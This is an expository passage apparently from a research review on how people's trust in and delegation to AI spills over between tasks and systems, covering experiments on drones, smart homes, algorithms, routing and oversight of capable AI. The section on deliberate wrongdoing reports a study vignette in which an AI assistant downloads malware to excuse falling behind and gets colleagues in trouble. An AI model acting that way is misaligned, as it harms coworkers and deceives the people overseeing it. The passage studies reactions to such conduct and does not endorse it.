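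Rice and colleagues measured characteristics including age, gender and income, but only negative feelings about failing automation predicted how much trust people lost in the devices that had not failed. They conclude that system-wide trust is widespread regardless of such characteristics. But only 49 people in the plane study read about a failure, and in a group that size a simple correlation has to exceed about 0.28 to be statistically significant. Modest differences, such as those between older and younger people, could easily have gone unnoticed.

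### Fighter pilots and drone swarms

Most participants in this research have been students or online volunteers with little experience of the equipment. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment by Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and colleagues with 13 experienced fighter pilots. In a realistic cockpit simulator, each pilot completed six missions while supervising four uncrewed aircraft. All the aircraft worked perfectly in two missions, and in each of the other four missions one aircraft made an error.

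Mator and Piper's *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems* describes how the faulty aircraft lagged behind the formation and then corrected itself. If the pilot didn't report this within 20 seconds, a controller pointed it out over the headset. At the end of each mission, the pilot chose one aircraft to attack an important target. The researchers also asked pilots how much they trusted the aircraft and how mentally demanding it was to work with them.

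A faulty aircraft did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the reliable ones. It did demand more mental effort, as the researchers expected. In some missions all four aircraft were the same type, either "Snake" or "Lion", and in others there were two of each. Mixing the types made no apparent difference, but the experiment had not detected a pull-down effect that mixing could reduce.

The study's most serious problem is its small sample. With 13 pilots, a simple comparison of each pilot's ratings with and without a faulty aircraft nearby has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least about 0.84 standard deviations, which is large. The chance of detecting a medium effect of 0.5 is about 38%. Mator and Piper had planned for 16 pilots, which would have helped only a little. Lyons told Dolan that the team found no evidence of contamination between technologies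 but that the study needs replication. The results give some reason to doubt that experienced pilots show a very large pull-down effect, but a moderate one remains quite possible.

If the pilots did judge their trust in each aircraft separately, their expertise may not be the reason. The error was mild and easy to see, and the controller made sure that every pilot knew which aircraft had made it, whereas someone watching gauges has to work out from repeated errors which aids are unreliable. The pilots' training also differed from the students', and their task differed from the gauge task in realism, so the comparison can't separate the effects of training and realism.

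Practice with a particular system may matter more than professional expertise. In *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022) point out that only three studies in this field ran over several days, and all three found component-specific trust. In two of them, John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems. When one occasionally failed, trust in it could change without affecting trust in the others. But a study of military cadets, who may have known the equipment somewhat better than ordinary students, found a pull-down effect. A better test would put pilots and students in the same simulator for several sessions, with more of each than Lyons and colleagues had.

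### One voice or four in a smart home

Another possibility is that people judge systems separately more easily when the systems seem like different individuals. Earlier attempts to make automated aids more distinct mostly failed. Lopez and colleagues describe one experiment in which four drones differed in colour, size and wing shape, and another in which people received feedback on every component. An unreliable component still lowered trust in the reliable ones.

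Lopez and colleagues used voices instead, in an experiment where 82 students set the lights in four rooms with a simulated phone app, either by moving sliders or by asking a voice assistant. Half had one assistant for the whole house, and half had four, one per room, each with its own voice. Every assistant worked perfectly for the first 12 rounds. Over the next 48 rounds, the living-room lights worked only 60% of the time, while the lights in the other rooms always worked.

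The table gives average trust on a scale from 0 to 100 and the share of rounds in which people used an assistant. The figures for the other rooms are averages of the three.

| | One voice: before | One voice: after | Four voices: before | Four voices: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, living room | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Trust, other rooms | 46 | 65 | 45 | 42 |
| Use, living room | 35% | 28% | 35% | 22% |
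| Use, other rooms | 34% | 51% | 36% | 35% |

With four voices, trust fell significantly only for the living room. With one voice, trust also changed for the other rooms, which Lopez and colleagues interpret as system-wide trust. But trust for those rooms rose by about 19 points, whereas a pull-down effect would have lowered it. The lights there always worked, so people with one assistant ended up with a more accurate opinion of them than people with four.

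The living room's failures may have raised trust in the other rooms by making them look better in contrast. Lopez and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people also trusted a reliable aid more when it appeared beside an unreliable one. Similarly, in the crop experiment under rare noise, people delegated the hard crop more often to a model that made mistakes on the easy one. Contrast alone doesn't explain why trust rose only with a single assistant, but perhaps people compare two parts of one assistant more readily than two separate assistants. More experience of flawless lights can't easily explain the rise, because people with four assistants had the same opportunity to gain that experience.

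The effect on behaviour is less certain. Lopez and colleagues report that the number of voices did not influence use, based on a non-significant test (p = 0.295). But average use of the other rooms' assistants rose by about 17 points with one voice and not at all with four, so a larger study might find a real difference. Participants also had little at stake, since they received course credit whatever they did and could easily move the sliders themselves. They rated their confidence in doing the task without help above 90 out of 100.

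### Failures by unrelated algorithms

The aids in these experiments belonged to the same aircraft or house, but Longoni, Cian and Kyung, in *Algorithmic Transference*, asked whether one organisation's algorithm can damage the reputation of another's. They ran 13 preregistered studies, mostly about government services, with 3,724 participants.

In the first study, people read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care fell from 56 hours a week to 32 after a recalculation. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision and half that a person had. Those who read about the algorithm then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm doing the same job in Kentucky was to make mistakes, and the rest rated a person doing that job. The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations. A survey of people with a background in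 technology gave a similar result.

Longoni and colleagues attribute this to out-group homogeneity, the tendency to see members of other groups as all alike. If people see algorithms as interchangeable, they will take one algorithm's failure as strong evidence that another will fail. In one study, 502 participants rated algorithms as more similar to one another than people doing the same work (5.60 against 4.46 out of 7). This perception statistically accounted for about 70% of the difference in expected failures. Scores on a 16-question test of knowledge about AI made no significant difference.

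A further experiment directly varied how similar the algorithms seemed. Some participants read that different contractors had trained the states' algorithms, which therefore had very little in common. Participants who were not told this rated the chance of failure at 5.28 for another algorithm and 4.39 for another person. Among those who were told, the ratings were 4.64 and 4.45, and the difference was no longer significant.

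That experiment is the best support for the explanation, because most of the others can be explained more simply. Everyone in them read about a failure, and no comparison group read about an algorithm that worked, so they don't show how people would have rated the second algorithm if they hadn't read about a failure. Some people may simply expect algorithms to make more mistakes than officials. Longoni and colleagues tried to address this by telling participants that 35–40% of benefit calculations were wrong on average, but that figure did not distinguish between algorithms and people.

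The effect also disappeared when a person made the final decision with the second algorithm's help. People may have expected the decision-maker to catch the algorithm's mistakes, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that they saw the two algorithms as less similar.

It can also be reasonable to treat algorithms as more alike than people. Two officials in different states have different training and habits, but two agencies may buy the same software, and two chatbots may run on the same underlying model. Longoni and colleagues argue that government systems are unlikely to be similar because agencies use different contractors or build their own, but participants who did not know this had little reason to assume the systems were different.

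The studies measured expected failures and willingness to apply for services, but not reliance on an AI's output. In one, 201 people who were expecting a child or had one under 18 read about errors in a benefits programme for poor families. They were about one point less willing, on a seven-point scale, to apply for those benefits in their own state when algorithms made both the errors and the new decisions. People who need benefits often can't choose who assesses them, so those who lose trust may go without the service.

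Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024), in *One Bad Apple*, suggest a different mechanism for spillover between unrelated algorithms, in which watching one algorithm do badly lowers people's belief in what humans and AI can achieve together. They also propose that a talent for divergent thinking, or coming up with varied ideas, might change this effect. The paper sets out a survey experiment with several kinds of algorithm-assisted task. If people come to doubt collaboration with AI in general, telling them that algorithms differ should help less than it did in the benefits experiment.

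### When an AI does something wrong on purpose

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) studied reactions to deliberate wrongdoing, rather than to inaccuracy like that of the benefits algorithm. In two preregistered experiments, people read about an assistant at work, either a human or an AI. In one version, the assistant intentionally downloaded malicious software to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind, and its colleagues got into trouble. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software and did its work. Participants then rated how likely the assistant, and others like it, were to act immorally.

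In the first experiment, with 720 people, wrongdoing by a chatbot raised the rating for chatbot assistants in general from 2.74 to 3.93 out of 7. Wrongdoing by a human raised the rating for human assistants from 2.67 to 3.49. The difference between the increases was not quite significant (p = 0.07).

In the second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and the questions were about all AIs and all humans. Ezal's wrongdoing raised the rating for AIs from 2.51 to 3.61 when Ezal was an AI, but the rating for humans barely changed when Ezal was human (4.05 to 4.15). People who read about the bad AI also thought that AIs in general deserved less moral concern.

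Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard and suggest that people see AIs as a more uniform group than humans. But even after reading about the bad AI, participants thought AIs less likely to act immorally than humans. Manoli and colleagues also mention inexperience with AI as a possible cause. Most adults have met thousands of people, so they learn almost nothing about humanity from one more dishonest assistant, while someone with little experience of AI could reasonably revise their opinion more. The experiments can't separate the two explanations because they didn't measure how similar participants thought AIs were.

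Judging an AI to be immoral can affect reliance differently from judging it to be incompetent. A wrong calculation is mainly evidence about an AI's ability to do similar calculations, whereas deliberate sabotage suggests that it might act badly in any task, which gives a user more reason to be wary of all its work. Whether that wariness should extend to a different AI depends on what the two share, such as a developer or a training method. Manoli and colleagues didn't ask whether participants would use another AI, and someone could think chatbots less moral while still trusting them to summarise a report.

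### Language-model agents

*Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) examines AI agents that check one another's work. Some models responded to one component's failure by checking others that had never failed. The paper compares this to collective punishment, because one unreliable part can increase the checking needed across the whole system. Failures close together also caused much more lasting suspicion than the same number spread out. The samples were very small (ten runs with failures and five without), and the results describe the behavior of models, not people.

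As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an equivalent test with human users. Researchers could give participants several language-model agents for different jobs, make one fail, and record how often participants delegate to the rest. If they told some participants that all the agents run on the same model, and others that each runs on a different one, they could see whether people adjust their trust to how much the systems have in common.

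## Choosing and designing systems when reliance spills over

A developer with a limited budget may have to choose between a model that is fairly good at everything and a specialized model that excels where its users are weak but makes mistakes in tasks they know well. The specialized model would often be the better choice if users always did the tasks they were better at and left the rest to the model. But its mistakes in familiar tasks may change how often people use it for unfamiliar ones, so the developer also has to predict how people will respond to those mistakes.

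### The value of a team across several tasks

Let $D_t$ be the share of decisions in task $t$ that a person delegates, $a_t$ the AI's accuracy there and $h_t$ the person's. If the cases people delegate are no harder or easier than the rest, the team's total value is:

$$V = \sum_t \left[ D_t a_t + (1 - D_t) h_t \right]$$

With spillover, $D_A$ depends on the AI's accuracy in task B as well as in task A. A small improvement in task B then changes the total by:

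$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial a_B} = D_B + (a_B - h_B)\frac{\partial D_B}{\partial a_B} + (a_A - h_A)\frac{\partial D_A}{\partial a_B}$$

$D_B$ is the direct gain on the decisions people already delegate. The middle term is the effect of delegating B more often, which helps only if the AI is better at B than the person. The last term is the spillover into task A, which matters most when the AI is much better than the person at A and is zero under choice independence. A developer who tests a model one task at a time will miss this spillover.

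The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a person makes the same number of decisions in each of two tasks, and the developer can build either of two models with equal average accuracy.

| | Familiar task | Unfamiliar task |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 90% | 50% |
| Uniform model | 80% | 80% |
| Specialist | 70% | 90% |

Suppose people delegate 20% of the familiar task to the uniform model but only 10% to the specialist, because they notice the specialist's mistakes. Accuracy on the familiar task is then 88% with either model, so the unfamiliar task decides which is better. If people delegate 80% of the unfamiliar task to the uniform model, their accuracy on it is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 50 = 74%. With the specialist, their accuracy is $50 + 40D$ percent, where $D$ is the share they delegate, so the specialist is better only if they delegate more than 60% of the unfamiliar task to it.

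The specialist is therefore the better choice unless delegation of the unfamiliar task is more than 20 points lower than with the uniform model. In the crop-forecasting experiment, errors on the easy crop changed delegation of the hard one by between −5 and +11 points, which would not be enough to reverse the choice. However, if the specialist were right 82% of the time on the unfamiliar task instead of 90%, a five-point fall in delegation would cancel its advantage.

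In this example, how often people do each task and how much of it they delegate can matter more than spillover. If people kept delegating 20% of the familiar task to the specialist, their accuracy on it would be 86% instead of 88%. That two-point loss would cancel an eight-point gain on the unfamiliar task if the familiar task made up four fifths of their decisions. A developer should therefore find out how often users do each task and whether they stop delegating work that the model does badly.

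### Training a model to complement its users

Developers usually train a model to be as accurate as possible by itself. Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, trained models to make the whole team accurate instead. For each case, their system either answers alone or pays a cost $c$ to ask a person. The usual approach trains the model first and then builds a rule for when to ask. Wilder and colleagues trained the two together, using recorded human answers, to minimise:

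$$\text{loss}\big(y,\; q\,h + (1-q)\,m\big) + c\,q$$

Here $y$ is the correct answer, $h$ is the person's answer, $m$ is the model's answer, and $q$ is the weight on asking the person. When $q$ is close to 1, the model's answer barely affects the loss, so training concentrates the model's limited capacity on cases the person won't handle.

The researchers tested the method on classifying galaxies and on detecting the spread of breast cancer in images of lymph nodes. They measured the total penalty for errors and requests for help. On galaxies, in the version of the method that estimates the value of a human answer, joint training reduced this penalty by an average of 39% for the simplest models and about 9% for slightly larger ones. On cancer images, the average reductions were about 5% for the simplest models and at most 2% for the slightly larger ones.

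The jointly trained cancer model made fewer errors on the images where pathologists made most of their mistakes, but more on images they almost always judged correctly. More than 68% of the pathologists' mistakes fell in a group containing just 10% of the images. A conventionally trained model was wrong on 29% of that group, while the jointly trained one made no errors there. The data set had only 127 images, so these percentages are based on few cases.

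Joint training helped most when models were small or when one kind of error was worse than another. Small models are less able than large ones to be accurate on everything. For current models, the method is probably most useful on tasks they still can't master.

The gains also depend on people behaving as they did in the training data. Wilder and colleagues used answers that people had already given, so nobody could get tired of receiving only difficult cases or lose confidence in the system. The system also controlled when a person was involved. If users can ignore the model, they may trust it less because of its extra mistakes on easy cases.

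*Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) builds that response into training. In its model, people keep their own answer when they feel confident. When they are unsure, they follow the AI with a probability equal to the share of their confident cases in which its answer matches theirs. This is a strong form of spillover, but it doesn't reverse the choice in the example above. If each question has two possible answers and errors are independent, the uniform model would match the person's answer on 74% of familiar cases and the specialist on 66%. Accuracy on the unfamiliar task would then be about 72% with the uniform model and 76% with the specialist.

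The researchers simulated users of several image classifiers, basing the users' errors and confidence on 4,644 labels from real people. The pictures showed everyday objects, which people usually recognise, and dog breeds, which they often don't. Without a classifier's help, the simulated users were right 65% of the time.

| Model | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, trained for its own accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
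| Aligned, trained to agree where people are confident | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Complementary, trained where people are unsure | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Trained for team accuracy under the assumed behaviour | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Aligned and complementary models combined | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The complementary model was nine points less accurate than the standard one but produced a slightly better team. The combination did best. For each picture, it shows the answer from the more confident of its two models, so it tends to agree with people about objects and correct them about dogs. But it was more accurate alone than with its simulated users, so they would have done better to accept every answer.

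Gaining trust through agreement also has a drawback that the simulation leaves out. The aligned model copies people's confident answers even when those answers are wrong. Simulated users never take advice on pictures where they are confident, so they lose nothing, but a real user might have accepted a correction. Nobody has shown that real people follow the assumed rule, and in one condition of the crop experiment, people relied more on the model for the hard task after it erred on the easy one.

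### A weaker model with independent information

The economist Alex Moehring argues that developers should pay more attention to what the user already knows. Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them*, interviewed him about an experiment in which more than 225 radiologists read chest X-rays with an AI system. The AI was more accurate than about three quarters of them, but access to it did not improve their average accuracy. They did better when the AI was confident and worse when it was uncertain.

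Moehring found that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its opinion as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. He suggests training AI systems on information that people aren't already using. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, he says a slightly weaker AI with independent information can sometimes produce a better team, because people no longer count the same information twice.

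Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, provide a model that can test the argument. Let $\tau_H$ and $\tau_A$ measure the strength of the person's and the AI's evidence, and let $\lambda$ be the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. Someone who gives the AI full weight and ignores the overlap will be right with probability:

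$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau_H + \tau_A}{\sqrt{2(\tau_H + \tau_A + 2\lambda\tau_A)}}\right)$$

The person or the AI alone is right with probability $\Phi(\sqrt{\tau/2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A person with $\tau_H = 1$ is therefore right 76% of the time. An AI with $\tau_A = 1.2$ is right 78% of the time, but if 80% of its evidence overlaps with the person's, the team is also right 78% of the time. A weaker AI with $\tau_A = 0.7$ is right 72% of the time, but the team is right 82% of the time if none of the AI's evidence overlaps with the person's.

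This supports Moehring's conclusion but only part of his explanation. Someone who allowed perfectly for the overlap would still score only 78.1% with the stronger AI. In this example, the weaker AI helps almost entirely because it brings new information rather than because it avoids double-counting.

Kong and colleagues also analysed data from 315 people who answered questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning with help from either GPT-4o or a small Llama model. People scored 61% alone and 82% with AI, but gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. The data don't include the trade-off Moehring describes, because GPT-4o was more accurate than Llama and also less redundant, with an estimated overlap of 7% compared with 13%. A direct test would give people either a strong model that duplicates their information or a weaker one that adds to it, and compare the teams' results.

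### Letting a rule assign the cases

Routing takes the choice of whether to rely on an AI away from the user. A rule sends each case to the AI or to a person, often according to how confident the AI is, so an opinion the user formed in another task can't change who makes the decision. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Fügener and colleagues (2022) in which delegation based on confidence made image classification more accurate than the AI alone.

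Jain and colleagues tested routing on a harder problem, checking whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. An AI checker was right on 87.7% of them and a majority vote of human raters on 80.6%. The researchers sent people the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. On these, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. The resulting gain is:

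$$\frac{280}{1918} \times (71.3 - 60.5) \approx 1.6 \text{ points}$$

That raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences, so the gain may be slightly overstated, but a range of other thresholds also beat the AI.

Routing across very different tasks has worked less well. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,886 questions involving expert knowledge, factual accuracy, long texts, reasoning and detecting deception. On the questions they used to test routing, the best routing rule scored 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for GPT-5-mini alone and 49.9% for majority votes of people without specialist training. The study had only about a 5% chance of detecting a gain as small as the one over GPT-5-mini, so routing may have added nothing.

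People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect router could have answered about 78% of them correctly. The actual routing rules achieved almost none of this gain because the AI was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. A developer who wants to route several tasks therefore has to check, for each one, whether the AI is more confident when it is right.

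*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) offers a way to choose a rule for which cases to automate, using data on how people behave. In its experiment, people judged whether statements were true after seeing the AI's estimate of the probability. Let $x$ be that estimate and $P(x)$ the share of people's judgements that are correct after they see it. If the AI's estimates are accurate, its more likely answer is correct with probability $\max(x, 1-x)$. The best rule automates a case when this exceeds $P(x)$ and otherwise gives it to a person. For example, if the AI's estimate is 95% and people who see it are right only 90% of the time, the AI should decide.

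In the experiment, the best policy automated the AI's confident judgements and left the uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's estimate on those uncertain cases made no detectable difference. The method predicted the accuracy of five policies to within 1.6 percentage points. The researchers estimated that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o, the best policy would still send some statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

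The method assumes something close to choice independence. $P(x)$ can depend only on the probability people see, so a 70% estimate must have the same effect whether or not the AI has just failed at another task. If failures at other tasks made people ignore the AI's estimates, the developer would have to measure $P(x)$ again.

Routing could also create a new kind of spillover. If people see an AI's advice only on cases where it has low confidence, they will see it where it is least accurate. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, the AI was right on 87.7% of all sentences but only 60.5% of those the rule sent to people. Raters who used the same AI in another task might greatly underestimate its accuracy. Telling them how the rule selects cases might help, but these experiments did not test that.

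People can also set the rules themselves. In conditional delegation, they decide which cases a model may handle before it is deployed. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) studies this approach in content moderation. It stops the latest mistake from changing every later decision, though mistakes in another task could still affect the rules people write. Both kinds of rule need evidence of how good the AI is. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) analyses how many answers human experts must evaluate before an organisation can safely release others without review.

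### Checking AI outputs together

Jain and colleagues and Xu and colleagues study routing because they want people to be able to supervise AI systems that outperform them, so both teams also tested whether an AI can help people with the cases that a rule sends them.

Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of help for fact-checkers against no help. The most useful was a list of search results and quotations without the AI's reasoning or verdict. It raised average accuracy on the low-confidence sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%. Where the AI's hidden verdict was right, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3%. Where it was wrong, accuracy was 64.0%, not significantly different from 61.5% without help. Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% where the AI was right but significantly lowered it where the AI was wrong.

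Combining routing with this evidence produced an overall accuracy of 91.3%, two percentage points more than routing with unaided raters. Practice may explain part of that difference, because the raters who saw the evidence worked later and some had taken part before. In a third round, when raters had even more practice, routing with unaided raters reached 90.3%. The quotations no longer improved accuracy, and a display that included the AI's verdict and confidence reduced it. Apparently, help that suits beginners can hinder more experienced people.

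Xu and colleagues tried a different display on 122 questions for which the AI's confidence was low. People saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points when the AI's main answer was right and by a non-significant 5.3 points when it was wrong.

The researchers see this as evidence of over-reliance. But if the display had led many people to abandon correct answers, they would have become less accurate where the AI was wrong, and they did not. The results fit a simpler explanation, that people often recognised a good answer when they saw one but got little help when the AI's main answer was wrong. This is still disappointing for supervision, because a supervisor is most useful when the AI is wrong.

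Xu and colleagues also had the model split each question into smaller ones and pass those it was unsure about to people. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts, lowered it by about 42 points on graduate-level science questions, and made no difference to detecting deception. Given a conversation about gardening, for instance, the model produced questions about gardening but none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. The sample for each type of question was small.

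Better models can make it harder to keep people checking carefully. Gérard Cachon, who studies business operations, told Wharton Human AI Research that employers must pay more to motivate careful inspection as AI improves, because inspectors find fewer errors. If an AI is wrong in 2% of cases, a reviewer reads 50 answers on average for every mistake. Spillover could make this worse if people who have seen an AI succeed in one task stop checking its work in another.

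### Experience in a trivia tournament

Other remedies try to improve the user's decisions. The simplest is experience. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied it in a competition between nine teams of experienced trivia players. Each team chose two AI teammates for a game. On one kind of question, the AIs could answer without permission unless the team had muted them for the rest of the game. On the other, the team gave its own answer, saw the AIs' answers with explanations and then made a final choice.

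Muting an AI was a form of delegation, because teams had to decide before they knew what it would answer. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs active. But 73% of the time they muted an AI later than the ideal moment, often after it had already lost them points. Another 18% of the time they muted it too early, by about ten questions in a game of 20.

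Teams made better use of advice that they could inspect. Their own first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%, which is higher than the 78% they would have scored by picking a correct AI answer whenever either of the two AIs had one. When the AIs disagreed, the share of teams' choices that were right rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament. Practice may not explain all of this improvement, because the themes of the questions changed between games.

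The tournament could have tested spillover, because teams still saw a muted AI's advice on the second kind of question. Gor and colleagues don't report whether an AI's bad answers on the first kind made teams less willing to take its advice on the second. Comparing good and bad AIs wouldn't settle this, since an AI that does badly on one kind may also do badly on the other. The researchers have released their data, so someone could compare AIs that gave equally accurate advice but had different records when answering alone.

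The older multi-day studies of automated aids are more direct evidence on experience, and all of them found component-specific trust. But they didn't compare people with more and less practice, and they covered separate components of a system rather than different tasks done by one AI.

### Records, tutorials and feedback

Gor and colleagues recommend showing users where an AI has succeeded and failed in each domain as they work, but they did not test this display. The closest test of whether it would prevent cross-task spillover is the crop experiment, in which participants could consult the model's record on each crop throughout. Spillover still occurred, so a separate record for each task is not enough to prevent it. Such a record may reduce spillover, but the experiment can't show whether it does because every participant had one.

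Training could teach users about an AI's weaknesses before they start using it. The World Economic Forum's *Can you trust your AI assistant?* (2022) describes a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that introduces people to a model gradually so they can see where it does well and badly. The method teaches them when to trust the model within a task, but the article doesn't describe any test of whether the training affects their reliance on it in a different task.

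Tutorials can also backfire. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) reports an experiment in which 249 people answered logic questions with an AI's help. Some completed a tutorial that showed them the correct answers and explained their mistakes. It helped people who had overestimated themselves rely on the AI more appropriately, but those who had underestimated themselves relied on it less appropriately afterwards. The researchers suggest that this second group came to feel superior to the AI. The overall improvement was not significant, and the study involved only one task.

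He and colleagues also describe an experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which a short lesson warned people that a model might do worse on unfamiliar kinds of data. The lesson reduced over-reliance on the model for such data. This is closer to the problem of spillover because people learned to separate cases, but all the cases belonged to the same task. A similar lesson about different tasks might cause spillover. If a tutorial shows the student from the opening example a chatbot's grammar mistakes, the student may stop asking it about travel. Showing the chatbot's successes in travel planning too would be a sensible precaution.

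*Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments, reports that people who know more about AI delegate in line with their own assessments of it. General knowledge of AI could therefore help users like those in the crop experiment who seemed to judge the model's accuracy correctly but still delegated too little. It wouldn't help users whose experience with another task had led them to misjudge the AI.

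Feedback should gradually lead people to judge an AI by its performance on the current task instead of by expectations carried over from another task. But people in the three-task experiment learned slowly from feedback, and in the crop experiment spillover persisted after training rounds with feedback. Neither experiment compared people who got feedback with people who didn't, so they don't show how much it helps.

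To test a remedy for spillover, researchers would have to randomize both whether the AI errs in the other task and whether users receive the remedy. None of these studies did both. The remedy works if it shrinks the effect of the other task's errors on delegation. An overall rise in delegation or accuracy would not show that the remedy works, since a tutorial could produce such a rise without affecting spillover.

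Such a test would need many participants. In the crop experiment, which had roughly 100 people in each group, delegation of the easy crop fell by 11 points under steady noise, with a standard error of about five points. At that precision, an experiment with four equal groups would need about 1,400 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a remedy that removed the whole effect, and about 5,600 for one that removed half of it.
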